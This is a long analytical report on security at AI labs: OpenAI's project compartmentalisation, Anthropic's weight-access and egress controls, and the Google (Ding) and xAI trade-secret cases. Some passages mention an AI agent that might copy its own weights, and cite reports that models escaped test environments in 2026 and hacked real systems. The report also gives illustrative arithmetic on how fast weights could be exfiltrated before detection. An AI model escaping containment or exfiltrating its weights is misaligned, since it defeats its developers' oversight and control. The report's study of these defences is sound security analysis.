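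SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) quotes one person who told the newspaper, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." An employee who needed one result from a project, like Dr. Chen in RAND's example, had to either enter the tent and learn far more than necessary or do without the result. The same person said that OpenAI later began giving people access only to what they needed. That change should help both security and the work, since all-or-nothing access forces the company to tell people either too much or too little. OpenAI has not said who grants access or whether employees can appeal a refusal, both of which Conjecture settled in writing.

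The *Financial Times* also reported several technical measures. OpenAI kept some systems offline so that intruders couldn't reach them over the internet. Its other systems blocked internet connections by default and allowed only those explicitly approved, whereas many companies allow connections to any address that isn't on a forbidden list. This restriction matters most for model weights, because of their size. Some rooms required a fingerprint scan for entry, and a fingerprint is harder to lend than a badge. None of these measures stops an employee from leaving with an idea in mind, so OpenAI also needed the rule about conversations.

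Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper, and the many later articles about tenting mostly repeat its reporting. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was "investing heavily" in security and privacy and was not responding to any particular incident. Two appointments it has publicly announced are consistent with that investment: Dane Stuckey, formerly of the data company Palantir, as head of information security, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as a board member. Calvin French-Owen, who described the locked Slack workspaces after leaving OpenAI, is one of the few named witnesses.

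In the same year OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which worked to keep model weights and other secrets from leaving the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report by The Information, to which OpenAI confirmed the change. OpenAI said it faced a wider range of threats as it grew. It may have been replacing people who had the wrong skills, or making a cut that it preferred to describe as a reorganisation. Either way, staff who know what normal behaviour looks like inside a company are hard to replace quickly.

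### The shared code underneath

Five people cited in a 2026 AsiaOne report said that for years OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. An employee might therefore have refused to discuss a project with a colleague who could read some of its code. The repository was dense and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The sources also said that much of the company's research documentation had been on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code.

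OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. Both accounts can be true, since "many projects" and "most sensitive work" may overlap very little. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

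In 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, gained access to OpenAI's monorepo, according to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. They began with a bug in OpenAI's public community forum and, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, combined two serious flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the repository, which let the researchers in. The attack took less than 72 hours. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped without reading any of it, so they showed that outsiders could get in but not how many secrets they could have found. Plumb points out that a monorepo makes it easier to work across a company's code but does not isolate projects as separate repositories would.

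Secret projects are also vulnerable to insiders. In October 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room that its executives used. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who was then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding it there. Officials called it an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A court filing describes regular contact between Alfozan and a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. No court has ruled on the charges. Rules that move sensitive talk out of shared spaces concentrate it in a few closed rooms, which become the obvious places to bug. RAND's espionage specialists had pressed for soundproofed and regularly searched rooms despite the doubts of some cybersecurity experts,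 and this case strengthens the specialists' argument.

OpenAI began assigning more people to security before it found the device. One source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI confirmed something close to this on 2 November, saying that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in a "security sprint" to find and fix weaknesses. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), the company will include outside researchers in the next sprint and pay more than four times as much for reports of critical flaws. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations whose evaluators would work inside the company.

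### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner made the fullest public argument for stricter secrecy. In *Situational Awareness* he estimated that better techniques reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. He expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their techniques secret. At his rate, a two-year lead is equivalent to having ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times as much. He estimated that American limits on chip exports perhaps tripled costs for Chinese companies, so leaking a single year's techniques would cancel the effect of those limits.

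He thought such secrets could be protected and pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street. People there had told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their secrets. The comparison is encouraging but skewed toward success, because people rarely hear about trading firms that lost their advantage.

Aschenbrenner gave two answers to the objection that secrecy would slow American companies down. He argued that governments will eventually demand strict security, and that companies that build it up gradually will suffer less than those that must introduce it all at once. He also argued that companies face a tragedy of the commons, in which a company that slows its research by 10% may lose to its competitors, although the country would gain if every company did the same.

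A 10% slowdown means about 1.2 months less progress a year. If American companies as a group are two years ahead of China, they lose 5% of that lead each year. But a company three months ahead of its nearest American competitor loses 40% of its lead in a year if the competitor does not slow down too.

Some evidence from OpenAI fits this account of the incentives. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation based partly on internal messages, reports that two employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time.

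Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker on how much of a lead secrecy would preserve. He compared an advantage that grows at 90% of full speed with no advantage, "with everything instantly stolen". Real theft is rarely so complete, and a thief also needs chips and skilled engineers. He also doubted that any private company could keep its weights from China if China made stealing them its first priority, and thought that would take something close to a government project. He did think companies could stop ordinary industrial espionage, which he believed was the threat they faced at the time. In mid-2024 he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but spies keep their successes secret, so it is hard to say whether he was right.

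Critics say tighter secrecy damages the research it protects. City AM argued that fewer people can improve a model when fewer are allowed to see it, and reported that tenting had frustrated some teams. It also raised the concern that fear of spies would turn into suspicion of the many Silicon Valley engineers of Asian descent. According to EconoTimes, the people who spoke to Reuters in 2026 said that extra controls take up engineers' time and slow the work, while relative openness helps AI companies recruit and encourages creative research. Nobody has published a measurement of the delay. The closest figure is that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers joined the security sprint, which included repairs to weak systems as well as any work on separating projects.

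The history that Aschenbrenner used to support secrecy also shows how it can hurt. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction. Early the next year Walther Bothe, in Germany, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. Without Fermi's figures to compare, the Germans did not notice the mistake and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers decisive in the failure of their bomb project. A team inside a tent can likewise miss an error that a colleague outside could have corrected.

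## Anthropic's controls on access to model weights

Most of Anthropic's staff use its models much as customers do, by sending text to a server that holds the weights and getting text back. Copying the weights requires access to the machines and storage that hold them, which Anthropic can restrict to a few people without stopping anyone else from using the model.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of its model Claude Opus 4, describes how the company controls access to model weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic's safety policy then required for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not confirmed it. Some of the protections filter what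 the model tells users. The rest protect the weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without the filters. A thief can also cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said his research group had removed this training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

### What it takes to open the weights

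A researcher at Anthropic who needs to work on the weights directly must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request when she makes it. Her permission then expires automatically. RAND recommends this kind of two-party authorization for transfers between compartments. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the company outlined the system in October 2024, along with tools that would let researchers do ordinary work without touching the weights.

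A thief who steals the researcher's password can't get in without her key. One who controls her laptop would have to wait until she used the key, then write a reason that convinced her colleague. The colleague is the weak point, because someone who has approved thirty sensible requests this week will probably not read the next one closely. Anthropic's report gives no figure for how often approvers refuse.

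Staff computers run only programs on an approved list, a control known as binary allowlisting. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". An attacker can still misuse a program that is on the list.

Anyone who could alter the code that enforces these rules could switch them off. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team to own the most important parts. To save time, Anthropic has Claude help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files, so the model plays a small part in protecting its own weights.

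Anthropic also collects security logs in one place, where software scans them for unusual activity, and it sets traps for intruders. Its 2024 plan included fake model weights as decoys. Honest employees have no reason to open a decoy, so an alarm triggered by opening one is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than an alarm about someone working odd hours.

These measures are among more than 100 new controls. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related work, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the standard. Anthropic's list of unfinished work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems could evidently still get around some of the controls.

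Much of this follows RAND's 2024 report on weights, which Anthropic's standard cites as guidance. In it, Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces everyone else uses to run the model.

### How long a copy would take

An egress control limits what data, or how much of it, can leave a protected system. Anthropic's version, which the company regarded as more unusual and experimental than its other controls, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are a large file, this makes them slow to steal. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the new standard, called the limits preliminary. The company hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had taken over much of its network would struggle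 to finish before someone noticed.

Anthropic did not give the permitted rate, so the figures below are only illustrative. They use the earlier example of a two-terabyte file with two bytes per weight. A thief might first compress the file to half a byte per weight, which would cut it to a quarter of its size but make the model somewhat worse. The time needed is the file's size divided by the permitted rate.

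| Permitted rate | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 231 days | 58 days |

The delay helps only if someone is monitoring for theft. Suppose the security team has a 20% chance each day of noticing it. At one megabyte per second, copying the full file takes 23 days, so a thief has about a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.8^23). Copying the compressed file takes 5.8 days, which raises the chance to about 27% (0.8^5.8). A speed limit that looks safe for the original file may be too high for a compressed version that is nearly as good.

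Anthropic can't set the limit too low, because customers' answers also have to leave the data centre. If a data centre produces a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes each, it must send out four megabytes every second. A limit of five megabytes per second would leave one megabyte per second spare, and a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary traffic would need 23 days to copy them in full. Anthropic could set much tighter limits on machines that don't serve customers. It would also have to limit the total flow across all exits, since a thief could otherwise use ten exits to copy the weights ten times as fast.

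These controls don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. They also don't protect algorithmic insights, because a five-kilobyte page of notes on a training method takes only five milliseconds to send at one megabyte per second.

### Attackers the standard left out

ASL-3 security was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. It covered activists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Such attackers can breach large companies. Ladish described how Lapsus$, a loose group he compared to teenagers, got into the chip company Nvidia by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools. The group stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

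The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. These insiders are people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The term depends on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the sales department without such access counts as a basic insider.

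Anthropic adopted this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state, and called the revision minor.

Whether the change was minor depends on how many people could request access, a number Anthropic's report does not include. If only a few dozen could, the company had excluded a small group that it could vet and watch closely. If most of the research staff could, the standard no longer covered most of the employees with a real opportunity to steal the weights. RAND's third level is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so on this point Anthropic promised less than RAND asks for. The exclusion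 also weakens the promise about outsiders, because a criminal group may work through the account of an employee with access, and controls that can't stop that employee may not stop the group.

Anthropic is probably better protected against insiders than it promised to be, because a sophisticated insider still needs a second person's approval. In the announcement, Anthropic also committed to further work on such threats. The timing suggests that the company might not have met its commitment as previously worded, but the log of changes doesn't show whether it had.

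Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for weapons, since a state with its own laboratories gains little from a model that helps beginners. But a state might want the weights so that it can catch up in AI, and it could pass them on to people who would gain a great deal from them.

Stopping a determined state would have cost far more than Anthropic was spending. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in early 2024 that most AI companies were between the second and third of RAND's security levels for protecting model weights. He thought reaching the fifth level might take five years of research and about a third of an AI company's budget.

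Some of Anthropic's partners run its models on their own machines, which gives attackers another way to reach the weights. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders. Ladish cites the American F-35 fighter project as an example of what can go wrong. Chinese hackers broke into less secure companies involved in the project and used that access to reach others.

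### The policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. A later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, according to the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, but in its policy it recommends stronger security for the industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop many state-sponsored groups. It recommends the same for models that could automate AI research, and adds that even the employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, should not be able to use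 these models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. Stopping the insiders it excluded in 2025 is therefore a goal for the whole industry, but Anthropic still hasn't promised to do it.

Anthropic has its own plans for models that automate research. It will fund unconventional projects, launched by April 2026, that aim for security against the best-resourced attackers. It also wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

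Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops to build defences while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument about secrecy. This is a fair reason not to promise shielded buildings or a long pause, but a weaker one for not promising insider controls that take a few minutes of a colleague's time.

The policy also shows that Anthropic sorts its staff by clearance. The company regularly publishes risk reports on its models, with some details removed. It promises to show the complete text to at least 200 employees, and a lightly edited version to everyone with regular clearance. A group of 200 is large for a compartment, and the earlier toy calculation puts its yearly chance of a leak at about 18%. Anthropic accepts this risk partly so that staff can object if the public version leaves out something important.

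Anthropic's latest such document, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), has an appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models. It lists weight security as a way to block harmful actions, alongside code review and sandboxes (closed environments for running a model). An AI agent working inside the company is in effect another insider, since it may have access to code and tools and might try to copy its own weights. Limits on outbound data (egress limits) work the same way whether a person or a model is sending it.

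The danger is plausible. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from several companies escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into real systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, identifies models' growing skill at hacking as the main cause of changes throughout the risk report, including those to weight security. However, hacking is not one of the four threats that Anthropic's policy is built around.

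Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ties its security to RAND's levels. In February 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. Anthropic's standard for models that could help with weapons was stricter, since it aimed to stop organised criminals and corporate spies. DeepMind also noted, as Anthropic later argued, that some protections lose much of their value to society if other developers don't adopt them.

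### Amodei on secrecy, and the delays of late 2026

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei compared Anthropic's need-to-know rule for compute multipliers, introduced in the previous few months, to the methods of intelligence agencies and resistance cells. He urged competitors to do the same because he thought leaks were bad for everyone in the long run, even though competitors' leaks helped Anthropic in a narrow sense. After reading about Leo Szilard, Amodei himself had shown only a few people an early paper on the benefits of ever more computing power.

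Amodei took little comfort from the lack of visible thefts of secrets from well-known technology companies, because thieves may use what they steal quietly and attackers usually succeed when they care enough about a target. He cited the recent theft of American officials' emails through Microsoft. He also expected data centres to need special physical protection, since a determined attacker might go in and take the data.

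He thought competition would do less for security than for safety research. Companies can publish safety research and use it to recruit people, but they have to keep much of their security work quiet. He suggested judging companies by their leaks, and said safety researchers might refuse to work for one that lost its model.

Accepting delays can also show that a company takes security seriously. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned delays to a recent model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to allow for more security. Six days later Amodei published an essay on the subject. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, with limits on employees' use of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a delay of at least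 six weeks to training.

These may be different delays, and "security" can mean several things. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that filters against misuse were not yet good enough, and also wrote about stronger monitoring and controls on the model's use inside the company. Neither measure is mainly a defence against theft of the weights. The spokesperson's remark might refer to such a defence, but Mills only paraphrased it. The delays are good evidence that Anthropic will give up time for safety in general, but weaker evidence that it will do so to protect weights.

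### Two accidents in March 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published confidential material twice. On 26 March the magazine *Fortune* reported that drafts for the company's website were open to anyone who knew where to look. Among them was an announcement of Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that the draft described as the company's most powerful yet. The system Anthropic used to manage its website made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up the system, and closed off access after *Fortune* contacted it.

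Five days later the company released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant. The package included a source map, a file that lets developers turn compressed code back into readable form. Outsiders used it to recover about half a million lines of source code, and copies spread quickly. Anthropic said that someone had made a mistake packaging the release, that nobody had broken in, and that no customer data or passwords had leaked.

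Neither accident exposed any weights. The first revealed unreleased results and plans, from which competitors learned that a stronger model was coming and roughly what Anthropic thought of it. They would have learned this at the launch anyway. The second was probably more useful to them because the code showed how Anthropic turns a model into a working programming assistant, including the instructions it gives the model and some unannounced features. This is practical know-how, close to an algorithmic insight, that competitors could apply to their own models.

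Neither accident tested the weight controls. Anthropic had put the files on the public internet itself, so nobody needed to steal a key or fool an approver. An egress limit would not have helped, because the source map was about 60 megabytes, which would take one minute to send at one megabyte per second. The weights are safer partly because Anthropic never has a reason to publish them, whereas it publishes web pages and software all the time. Useful safeguards for those would be a program that checks each release for files that don't belong in it, and a website system that keeps drafts private until a second person approves them.

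## Employees who took files: the Google and xAI cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the company's files for almost a year. Google learned how much he had taken only after someone outside the company reported a talk he had given in Beijing. At his trial in January 2026, Google's security staff had to explain under oath why they had missed the copying, which companies rarely have to do in public.

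### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to see confidential information about the hardware in those data centres, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it. He uploaded files to a personal cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

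Prosecutors kept raising their estimate of how much he had copied. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500 confidential files, and its replacement a year later put it at more than 1,000. By June 2026 the government's total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

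Those documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They were closer to algorithmic insights than to model weights, because they could help someone build the systems for training a model but did not include a model to run. The government did not accuse Ding of taking weights. Prosecutors said the documents would let a competitor skip much of the design work. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to reproduce even parts of Google's system.

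The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from trial evidence, describes an engineer whose job search was going badly. One Chinese company thought he had too little experience in GPU research, and another worried that his skills suited only Google's in-house systems. In May 2022 he spoke by video with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. He began uploading files that month. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, and he accepted without telling Google. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large clusters of AI chips. That November, while still employed by Google, he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would copy Google's platform, improve it and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

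### Why no alarm went off

Google had guards, cameras, two-step logins and regular security training. It also had several controls aimed at employees who misuse legitimate access.

| Control | What happened with Ding |
|---|---|
| Employment agreement barring rival work and private use of secrets | He signed it in 2019 and hid his ties to both Chinese companies |
| Access to sensitive files limited by job | His job covered at least some of the secrets |
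| Software that logs transfers and looks for leaks | It logged his uploads, but Google noticed none of them for 18 months |
| Limited network access for staff visiting China | He uploaded files from China on 2 December 2023 |
| Alert when a person's badge and login are in different places | Google missed the mismatch |
| Signed statement that he had deleted all company files | It was false |

Matt Linton, a member of the Google team that investigated Ding, testified that the way Ding copied documents had removed details such as the author and the original folder. The monitoring software used those details to identify sensitive material.

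The software also had to sort through the six million uploads and downloads it recorded each day, or about two billion over the period when Ding was copying. If each of his 1,255 documents counted as one event, they made up roughly one in every 1.7 million events. A detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless transfer in 100,000 would still raise 60 false alarms a day.

Google could have used a simpler check that counted how many files each employee sent to a personal account. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, so this check might have flagged him without identifying any of the files. RAND's third level includes software of roughly this kind.

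Google had designed the location alert for a case much like Ding's. It was supposed to notify the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in California while their account logged in from another country. Ding gave his badge to an intern, who scanned it on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in China. She testified that employees often did this for one another after Google began requiring staff to return to the office. The attendance rule had thus given employees who weren't stealing anything a reason to falsify badge records, which made the records less useful for detecting theft.

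### The investigation that Google closed

Google did catch Ding once before the tip. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was changing jobs and might try to recruit his colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called him by video on the morning of 8 December in California. Ding took the call in a dark room in China, where it was 1 a.m. He said he had no other job and was not looking for one, and he signed the statement about deleting files. Fuller then closed the case.

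Google already had logs that contradicted the statement, going back to the first uploads in 2022, but no one searched them for another three weeks. During that time, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open a series of internal documents, and Google's system blocked his access to some of them.

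Google received the tip about his Beijing talk that night. It suspended his access about an hour later, then searched the old logs and found the uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That criticism seems fairest for the three weeks after Fuller's call, when Google had a suspect and a full set of logs but took his word. The first uploads were harder to spot, though Ding drew attention to himself by advertising Google's technology from a stage. An engineer who had copied the same files and kept quiet might have left with them without the theft being detected or counted.

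### Theft without espionage

On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To be guilty of economic espionage, a person must intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft would benefit one. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company.

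Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had sought Chinese state bodies as customers and partners, but only months after the uploads he was charged over. Chhabria thought this showed that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. On this view, Google's controls had failed to stop a disorganized engineer acting without a spy agency's support.

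On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The maximum sentence was ten years for each theft count. The restitution is slightly more than Ding would have earned in a year at Rongshu. That amount would not deter a thief who expected to found a successful company, but prison and the end of a career at American technology companies might.

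Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### What the law counts as a secret

A company can dismiss someone for leaking under its own rules, as OpenAI has done, but in court it has to show that the information was a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) lists three requirements: the information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. A company's access lists, labels and exit procedures are evidence of whether it met the third requirement.

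Ding's lawyers challenged Google on all three. They said that Google had published some of the technology in patents, and that a single document was worth little without the data centres on which Google had spent billions of dollars. They also argued that Google had protected the documents poorly, since more than 160,000 people at the company could open many of the 105 documents and some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Google had marked other documents "Confidential" unnecessarily, including one that contained a cartoon.

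Prosecutors, by contrast, said in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to a subset of employees whose jobs related to them. Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different documents, or if the subset was very large.

A list of 160,000 people is close to useless as a security measure. If each person had the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of leaking used in the earlier toy calculation, Google should have expected about 160 leakers a year. Yet the jury convicted Ding on all seven theft counts, one for each category of secret, so it evidently thought Google had done enough to protect at least some documents in each. The government's case included Google's badges, logs, signed agreements and training.

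A company could therefore meet the legal test with security at roughly the first or second of RAND's levels and still fail to stop an engineer from taking its secrets. But companies would be unwise to copy Google's labelling. If a company marks a cartoon "Confidential", its employees learn to ignore the word, and a defence lawyer can argue that it never meant anything.

Exit paperwork can similarly both protect files and provide evidence. The statement Ding signed on 8 December did not protect Google's files, but it gave prosecutors a dated record of his lie. At trial, they used his deception of the investigator as evidence that he knew he was doing wrong.

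### xAI against Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, tried to hold a competitor responsible for what former xAI employees had allegedly taken. It first sued one of them, former senior engineer Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential information about Grok. It also tried to stop him from sharing what he knew. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026).

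In September xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other secrets there. xAI named eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time and alleged that two of them had stolen code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Two weeks later xAI filed a longer complaint alleging a "coordinated pattern" of theft, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. xAI also explained in the new complaint how it had protected its secrets, since it would have to pass the same test as Google.

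On 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI because xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but not by OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told anyone to steal, or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there. The recruiter's conversations with two of the employees were not enough, because xAI did not say that the recruiter had asked for the code.

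Lin gave xAI three weeks to try again. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, and OpenAI accused it of trying to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, saying xAI should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's March complaint focused on Li and cited OpenAI's questions about his past work. Lin held on 15 June that asking a new hire about an earlier job is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Lin dismissed the case for good, calling further attempts "futile".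 She did not decide whether Li took anything, which is the subject of xAI's separate suit against him.

After one of the rulings, the litigator Sarah Tishler said that hiring from a competitor "is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one" (Beck Reed Riden, *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*). She added that even downloaded files and suspicious timing don't prove that the new employer received or used the secrets.

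A company in xAI's position may be able to tell from its own logs that a file left, but the evidence of where the file went is on the competitor's computers. A plaintiff can usually demand that evidence only if its suit survives the early stages, and under Lin's rulings it needs some of the evidence to get that far. Google's case shows that a company has a much better chance against the person who took the file, although a competitor may already have learned what was in it by then.

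The strict rule makes sense. If a few suspicious departures were enough to force OpenAI to open its files, any AI company could sue a competitor to see the competitor's secrets or to frighten its own staff out of leaving.

### Changing jobs in California

In much of the world, employers can use non-compete agreements to stop departing staff from joining a competitor for some months, but California courts won't enforce them against ordinary employees. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that keep people from practising a lawful profession or trade, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the rule has also applied to agreements signed in other states.

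A California employer also cannot get around this by arguing that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in the new job. A state appeal court rejected that argument in 2002 in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, a dispute between two lock makers. The employer needs evidence that the person has misused a secret or threatens to.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a researcher can join a competitor without relocating. A competitor that wants to know how another lab works will usually find it easier to hire one of its engineers than to break into its network. The engineer can be useful without doing anything wrong, because people can legally take their skills and general experience to a new job.

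Employers have more power over people who still work for them. Google's agreement barred Ding from doing competing work while he was employed there, and he broke it by taking the job at Rongshu. He could have resigned first, left the files behind and built the same kind of company. Casey Boome, a prosecutor, told the jury that leaving Google to start a business in China was not a crime.

A company can't stop employees from leaving, so its exit procedures have to focus on files. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises AI companies to recover a departing employee's devices, check the security logs and require a sworn statement that the person has kept nothing. It also recommends monitoring valuable employees more closely when they are interviewing elsewhere or selling their shares, before anyone resigns.

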